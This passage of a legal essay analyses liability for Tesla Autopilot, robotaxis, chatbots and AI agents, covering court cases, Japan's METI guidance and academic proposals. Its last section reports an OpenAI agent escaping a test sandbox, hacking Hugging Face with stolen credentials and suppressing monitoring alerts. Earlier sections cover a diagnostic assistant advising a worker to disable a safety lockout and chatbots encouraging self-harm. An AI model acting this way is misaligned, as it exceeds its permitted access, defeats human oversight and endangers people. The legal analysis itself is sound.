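They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate because drivers had to find them in an electronic manual on the touchscreen, which McGee had never read.

Florida lets a claimant rely on the consumer expectations test, a reasonable alternative design, or both. The first two theories of defect had obvious alternative designs. General Motors already restricted its system to suitable highways, and the NTSB had recommended such limits to Tesla. Tesla's expert agreed that the company could have imposed them in 2019. Tesla replied that industry guidance let the driver decide where to use a Level 2 system, but the judge held that following industry standards does not conclusively disprove a defect.

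The third theory shows why the consumer expectations test can matter so much for software. Mary Cummings, an expert for the claimants, could not say how Tesla should have redesigned the system to respond to what it had detected, and said that was a question for Tesla's engineers. If the claimants had been strictly required to show an alternative design, this might have ended that part of the case. Judge Bloom allowed the evidence because an expert could instead show that the car had not performed as a reasonable consumer would expect.

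Tesla's publicity helped establish that expectation. A 2016 company video included the line "The car is driving itself", and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had claimed that Autopilot was safer than human drivers. McGee had not relied on Musk's statements when buying the car, but he described Autopilot as a "copilot" that he expected to avoid crashes. A company's advertising can therefore raise the standard its product must meet, even if the manual contains many warnings.

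The plaintiffs argued that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects, since experts had not settled how to classify them. This theory would have been useful to future claimants, but Judge Bloom dismissed the claim because the plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's Autopilot differed from Tesla's intended design. She also treated manufacturing defects as flaws in an individual item rather than a whole product line, which leaves little room in Florida for Turner and Richardson's idea of a "generic manufacturing defect".

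Tesla's best argument was that Autopilot had not caused the crash. The claimants' experts accepted that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. But the judge held that a crash can have more than one cause, and that a jury could find that Autopilot had made McGee complacent, especially as the car had locked him out of the system 23 times in three months for inattention. He had often restored it by pulling over and shifting into park and then back into drive.

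The claimants had already settled a separate lawsuit against McGee, according to Fortune (2025). In August 2025 the jury valued their losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's 33% share about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Jurors do not give reasons, so we cannot tell from the verdict which of the proposed defects persuaded them.

The trial judge refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, according to Ifeng's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit over Fatal 2023 Autopilot Crash, Avoiding a Jury Trial* (2026). Tesla appealed. Ifeng also reported that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeal court to overturn the award or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court based that limit on Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall from $200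 million to about $129 million. The states argued that excessive punitive damages would discourage useful innovation.

In February 2025, a Florida appeal court had refused to let the claimant in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, seek punitive damages because the evidence suggested that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and complied with industry and regulatory standards. Judge Bloom distinguished that decision because the *Benavides* claimants had evidence that Tesla knew about the danger, that other makers had avoided it and that Tesla could have done the same. In both cases, whether a feasible alternative existed affected how blameworthy the company seemed as well as whether its product was defective.

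### Other cases about driver assistance

Juries have also found for Tesla. In April 2023, a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by a driver whose car had swerved into a kerb on a city street while on Autopilot. That October, another California jury found no manufacturing defect in a car that had left a highway and hit a tree, killing its driver. Marquette Law School calls this the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash and notes that the driver had been drinking.

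Who the victims were may explain part of the difference. In the earlier California cases, the people suing had been in the Tesla, and a jury could conclude that the driver had accepted responsibility for supervising it. Benavides Leon and her boyfriend had been standing beside a parked car, so a warning to McGee could have protected them only if he obeyed it. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes theirs as the first such case in which the victim was a third party.

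Most claims never produce a verdict. In February 2023, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a fire engine that was blocking a California freeway after an earlier accident. The driver died, and his brother was badly hurt. The family claimed that the product was defective and that Tesla had misled buyers. In May 2025, the judge let the misrepresentation claim continue and called the name "Autopilot" misleading. Tesla settled in September 2026 on undisclosed terms. It had settled another case that June, about a pedestrian's death involving Full Self-Driving. Neither settlement gives later courts a ruling on the software.

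Claims based purely on advertising raise a separate issue. Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reports that in October 2026 a federal appeal court undid a class action accusing Tesla of misleading buyers about its cars' self-driving abilities. Makers can learn little from that ruling about how safely their software must drive.

Claimants who do go to court still need evidence about the design. In a January 2026 judgment reported by Insurance Journal (2026), a driver who blamed a Tesla touchscreen for her crash lost without a trial. She had no expert, no evidence that a safer alternative was feasible and no evidence ruling out other causes. The case was not about driving software, but the same gaps in evidence would be at least as damaging to a claim about driving software.

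NHTSA has also treated driver attention as a design issue. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent driver misuse. The remedy added warnings and checks on the driver, and left the steering and braking largely as they were. A few months later, NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy had worked, because crashes had continued.

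Japan's best-known judgment on driver assistance is a criminal one. In April 2018, the driver of a Tesla fell asleep on an expressway near Tokyo with Autopilot on. The car hit a group of people who had stopped after an earlier accident, and killed one of them. The defence blamed the system. In March 2020, the Yokohama District Court convicted the driver of negligence because he should have stopped driving when he became sleepy, and gave him a suspended three-year prison sentence. The victim's family sued Tesla in California, but a judge there dismissed the case so that it could be heard in Japan. The conviction does not settle whether the car was defective under Japan's Product Liability Act.

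### Cases in which the software was driving

Courts have decided far less about cars that drive themselves. The motorcyclist injured in the December 2017 collision with a Cruise car that was changing lanes in San Francisco sued General Motors for negligence. The complaint treated the car's driving much as it would have a person's, as Koopman and Widen recommend. But General Motors settled in 2018, so no court decided whether a company can be liable in that way for its software's driving.

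The relatives of the woman killed in Tempe settled with Uber within weeks. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the safety operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Cruise also settled with the pedestrian its car had dragged, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million. The two civil claims and the criminal case were strong candidates for a ruling on how driving software should behave, but all three ended without one.

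Companies have good reasons to settle such cases. The car's own recordings show what happened, there may be no careless driver to share the blame, and a finding of defect could be used against the company in claims over every other car with the same software. Companies may settle as much because of those risks as because of any view of what the law requires, so the settlements are poor evidence of which test a court would adopt.

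*Benavides* fills only part of this gap. Two of its three design theories, about where drivers could use Autopilot and how it monitored their attention, depended on the risk that a human would stop watching, which does not arise in a car without a driver. The first of these still has a driverless counterpart, because a company can send its cars onto roads or into weather they cannot handle, as Waymo's flood recall shows. The third theory, that the car detected a danger and did not respond, applies most directly. Judge Bloom let the jury consider it under the consumer expectations test, but McGee's inattention was part of the same case. No court in these cases had to decide whether software driving alone had chosen a reasonable speed, or whether a fleet's good record could excuse one bad decision.

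## Chatbots and AI agents

Courts have less evidence and fewer standards for judging a chatbot that gives harmful advice than for judging a self-driving car. The same applies to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, such as dealing with customers or writing and running code. With a car, a court could at least count its miles, consult the traffic code and ask what a careful driver would have done.

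An accident rate has to be calculated per unit of use, such as miles driven. Two chatbot apps could each be used for a million hours a month, one in ten million short conversations and the other in a million long ones. If each chatbot encouraged someone to hurt themselves in ten conversations a month, the apps would be equally dangerous per hour, but the second would be ten times as dangerous per conversation. Miles are a good unit for cars because passengers need to travel a certain distance whoever drives, but nobody needs to spend a certain number of hours with a chatbot, so a company could lower its hourly accident rate just by keeping people talking.

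The human comparison often fails too. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, gives the example of a general household assistant that malfunctions and burns the house down. No human job resembles the assistant's closely enough to provide a normal error rate. The comparison can also become circular. If nearly all doctors diagnose an illness with the same model, the model's error rate will match theirs, however high it is.

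Conversation has no equivalent of the traffic code either. A court can still ask whether a feasible change would have prevented the harm, or how much safety people were entitled to expect. If the software has taken over a recognisable job, the court can also compare it with a human doing that job.

### AI that assists and AI that people rely on

METI first divides AI by how people use it. Assisting AI helps a person make a decision, while relied-on AI makes the decision in the person's place. METI thinks most current AI is the assisting kind.

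A system must meet two conditions to count as relied-on. First, letting it make the decision must bring benefits that would be hard to get if a person reviewed each result, such as handling a huge volume of work. Second, the whole process, including any human checks, must be at least as accurate and safe as a reasonable person doing the same job. If that comparison is difficult, METI would let the system's benefits count in its favour, unless the system could seriously harm someone's life or health.

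| | Assisting AI | Relied-on AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the business using it must do | Judge the output with the care its work normally requires | Build and run a process that keeps the risk low, without having to catch every wrong output |
| What the developer must do | Explain the system's limits, and design against risks that users cannot easily foresee or control | Take reasonable design measures to reach and maintain the required safety, and explain how to control the remaining risks |

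Japanese courts have treated older machines in similar ways. In 2018 a district court rejected a claim by a driver whose car was scratched on a narrow, overgrown road that the satnav had suggested, because the driver could see the road and should have judged it independently. But in cases about stolen bank cards, the Supreme Court looked at how the bank had set up and managed the whole cash machine system, because no clerk approves each withdrawal.

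Developers have an obvious reason to call their products assistants, because less is then required of them. METI's classification also depends on what the system does and where people use it, so the label alone should not determine the classification.

### The robot's diagnostic assistant

In one of METI's warehouse cases, a robot has a built-in troubleshooting assistant based on a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. The battery overheats and the robot raises an alarm that prohibits charging. The assistant attributes the alarm to a temporary sensor fault and tells a worker to disable the safeguard. The worker does so, the battery catches fire, and the fire spreads to the warehouse company's goods.

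METI thinks Japan's Product Liability Act could cover this assistant as part of the robot, even if the model runs on a remote server, because the maker supplies the assistant and the robot as one system and the advice appears on the robot's screen.

If the assistant is relied-on AI, a court can compare its advice with an ordinary technician's. METI thinks the advice would very probably fall short of that standard, because the assistant recommended switching off a safeguard despite a warning about the battery's temperature. If the assistant only assists, and the maker has explained that it can be wrong, METI would not treat the bad diagnosis as a design defect.

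Under either classification, the robot may be defective because an ordinary worker could disable the safeguard. This reasoning applies the alternative design test, which works well here because the maker could have locked the setting without improving the language model. The company might still recover less than its full loss if it had not trained its staff to question dangerous advice.

METI wants the manual to state clearly whether staff may rely on the assistant. I doubt that a manual should matter much. The worker consults the assistant because they do not know how to repair the robot, so they cannot easily correct its advice. A court should be reluctant to call a system "assisting AI" when its intended users cannot check what it tells them.

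### The customer-service agent

In METI's other case, a company that sells online courses uses an AI agent to answer most customer enquiries. A customer asks whether a course qualifies for a public subsidy. The company's own records list the course as ineligible, but the agent finds web pages suggesting that the subsidy is widely available. The agent tells the customer that the course qualifies and encourages them to buy it.

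Product liability does not help this customer, because they lost only money and the software that misled them is not part of any physical product. METI therefore considers negligence, where the same two categories apply. The agent could qualify as relied-on AI because it shortens waiting times and gives specific answers at night and on holidays. The company would then have to show that its process handled important questions as reliably as a reasonable employee would, perhaps by passing difficult ones to a person. The developer would have to ensure that the agent handled outside information properly, and explain when a person should step in.

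If the agent is not accurate enough for that, the company should use it only to help its staff. The company might then be negligent if it has too few people to check the answers.

METI thinks a clear notice that AI writes the answers and may make mistakes could help show that the company took reasonable care. That seems lenient when the company already had the correct answer. A rule giving the company's own records priority over web pages would have prevented this mistake.

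Other legal systems may treat such errors as bad service. Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, suggest that a chatbot's false information about a refund policy could be a "deficiency" under India's consumer protection law. However, that law does not cover free services, and its definition of harm for product liability excludes purely economic loss.

### A malfunction rule for negligence

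Someone who sues an AI developer for negligence normally has to prove what the developer did wrong, such as skipping a safety test. Ramakrishnan would adapt the malfunction rule from product liability, so that claimants could reach a jury by proving only that the model clearly malfunctioned. The jury could then infer carelessness, but would not have to. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had been careful.

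Ramakrishnan suggests two ways to recognise a malfunction. The model might behave in a humanlike way that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or it might violate a clear safety expectation held by its user or by others. A chatbot would malfunction in this sense if it encouraged someone to kill themselves or confirmed a psychotic user's belief that a relative is plotting murder.

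The proposal is meant to spare claimants the expense of finding evidence and experts. Many independent testers of AI models are former employees of the developers and depend on them for access. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to product liability partly because it also covers models that a company uses internally, gives away or loses to theft.

American negligence law rarely compensates purely financial loss or emotional distress. If a carelessly developed AI sales agent defrauded a customer, the customer might have no negligence claim against the developer. Ramakrishnan would therefore give developers a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. Existing law would then set some of the standards for agents' behaviour, as the traffic code does for cars.

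The proposal assumes that such behaviour is strong evidence of carelessness, because the developer either missed a serious risk or knew about it and released the model anyway. That inference is less certain for a widely used chatbot. At a billion conversations a week, a failure that occurs once in 100 million conversations happens ten times a week, so even a careful developer would face claims. A jury would learn more from the number of similar failures than from the single conversation in front of it. This is a good reason to let the developer rebut the inference with evidence, as both versions do.

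### Poisonous mushrooms and false promises

Ramakrishnan uses a harder example to make a different point. A user asks a chatbot whether a type of mushroom is edible, the chatbot says yes, and the user is poisoned. Ramakrishnan argues that the developer's liability should not depend on whether the model invented the answer or took it from a faulty database the developer supplied.

It is unclear whether the malfunction rule would help this user. A person who gave the same answer by mistake would not have committed a crime or an intentional wrong. People expect a chatbot not to tell them that a poisonous mushroom is safe, but they may also know that chatbots make mistakes. If the model is nearly always right, the error looks like a performance limit, as a failure to detect a pedestrian usually does.

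The claim is stronger if the malfunction is that the chatbot answered at all, because a developer may be able to stop it from declaring wild mushrooms safe to eat, even though it cannot guarantee perfect identification. Whether the rule applies therefore depends on how the court describes the failure. The developer might also invoke free speech, which was part of the reason a federal appeal court in 1991 refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia liable for injuries caused by the book's errors.

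METI's subsidy case raises a different problem because the agent had access to both the company's records and the web pages. A salesperson who had read the records and lied to make a sale would have committed fraud, while one who believed the web pages would have made a mistake. Ramakrishnan thinks an AI agent can have intentions in the relevant legal sense if it pursues goals, but a court would still have to work out why it gave the false answer, which could require the technical evidence that the rule is meant to make unnecessary.

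### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

American courts have begun to consider design-defect claims against chatbot makers. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell, took his own life. He had become increasingly dependent on the chatbot characters in the Character.AI app, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*, which takes her side.

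The companies asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that software is not a product. On 21 May 2025 the court let the design claim continue. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that the app counts as a product for claims about alleged defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. The judge accepted that what the characters told the boy may have harmed him, but reasoned that "these harmful interactions were only possible because of the alleged design defects" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*).

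The distinction between expression and design is hard to maintain for a chatbot. A character's remark about suicide is expression, but the lack of a filter to block it is a design choice. A lawyer can restate almost any complaint about a chatbot's words as a complaint about a missing filter, so the distinction may exclude few claims.

Garcia's lawyers mainly attacked features that made the characters seem human. The company had advertised "AI that feels alive", which could also raise the level of safety users expect. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) also objected to a memory feature that builds a psychiatric profile of children. These features have fairly obvious alternatives, such as a less human manner or a shorter memory for young users. Filters are harder to judge, because one that ended every conversation about suicide would also cut off people looking for help.

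Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Google stayed in the case because the alleged facts supported the theory that it had "substantially participated" in integrating its models into the app. Google strongly disagreed and said it had not created, designed or managed the app. The legal scholar Sharkey (2024) had argued in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that the developer of an underlying model could be liable in such cases for supplying a defective component.

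Sharkey also thinks AI should count as a product because it can cause harm on a massive scale. Scale is a good reason for some form of liability, but it does not help a court decide whether a particular reply was defective. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early rulings like this one may give claimants false hope or encourage enough lawsuits to destroy the AI industry.

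*Garcia* is a limited precedent. The judge decided only that the claim could proceed, and the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with four related cases, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. The closest verdict concerns social media. Kumar and colleagues report that a California jury found Meta and Google liable for features such as autoplay and algorithmic recommendations, which a woman blamed for harming her mental health as a child. Both companies reportedly plan to appeal.

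### The suits against OpenAI

Families and users have brought many similar claims against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, including seven filed on one day in November 2025. In Ramakrishnan's list of the main chatbot cases, *Garcia* is the only one with a ruling on whether the claims can proceed, and the OpenAI cases appear only as complaints.

The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. The testing allegation is about the company's conduct, so it fits negligence best. It could also support a design claim if the missing tests would have revealed a problem that OpenAI knew how to fix.

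Later complaints cover a wider range of harm. A man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT deepened his delusions because it lacked safeguards (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). A pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In the pastor's case, a court can compare the advice with what a competent nurse would have told him. The two sides in the delusion case would not agree on a comparison, since the claimant might propose a therapist and OpenAI a search engine.

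OpenAI may be able to win some cases without a court ruling on whether ChatGPT's design is defective. A woman suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### Proposed and existing statutes

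Congress could settle some of these questions. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal law on principles drawn from product liability. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article still lists it as a proposal. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

California has passed a law that stops defendants from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously. The law does not define a defect, so a claimant still has to show what was wrong with the system. Another California law lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, and legislators in Michigan and Florida have proposed similar rights for minors.

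### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state calls the company a "public nuisance" and wants a court to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them.

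The case raises the same question about foreseeable behaviour, even though the state does not have to prove a product defect for this claim. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint describes the danger broadly, as models that disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and deceive the systems monitoring them. As with the development risk defence, the broader description makes it much easier to show that the company should have been prepared, even if nobody could have predicted that the agent would find this particular vulnerability.

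Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. The disclosure supports an order to improve safeguards now, but it does not by itself show what OpenAI could have foreseen before July.

OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This reply may help the company argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it also suggests that the risk was well known. OpenAI says it has since strengthened its safeguards.

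California's allegations against OpenAI concern missing "safeguards and monitoring" (Bonk 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). A court could therefore ask whether OpenAI should have isolated and monitored its agents better, without deciding how to train a model that never tries to escape. Waymo likewise began its flood recall by limiting where its cars could drive.

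Product liability would probably not cover a break-in like this, because OpenAI was testing the agent rather than supplying it to anyone. Negligence law might not cover it either. In Ramakrishnan's example, a model repeatedly enters someone's database without damaging it, and the owner's only loss is the cost of investigating and improving security. A person who did this might break federal computer crime law, but ordinary tort law offers the owner no compensation. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could fill the gap by basing a new duty for developers on the criminal statute.
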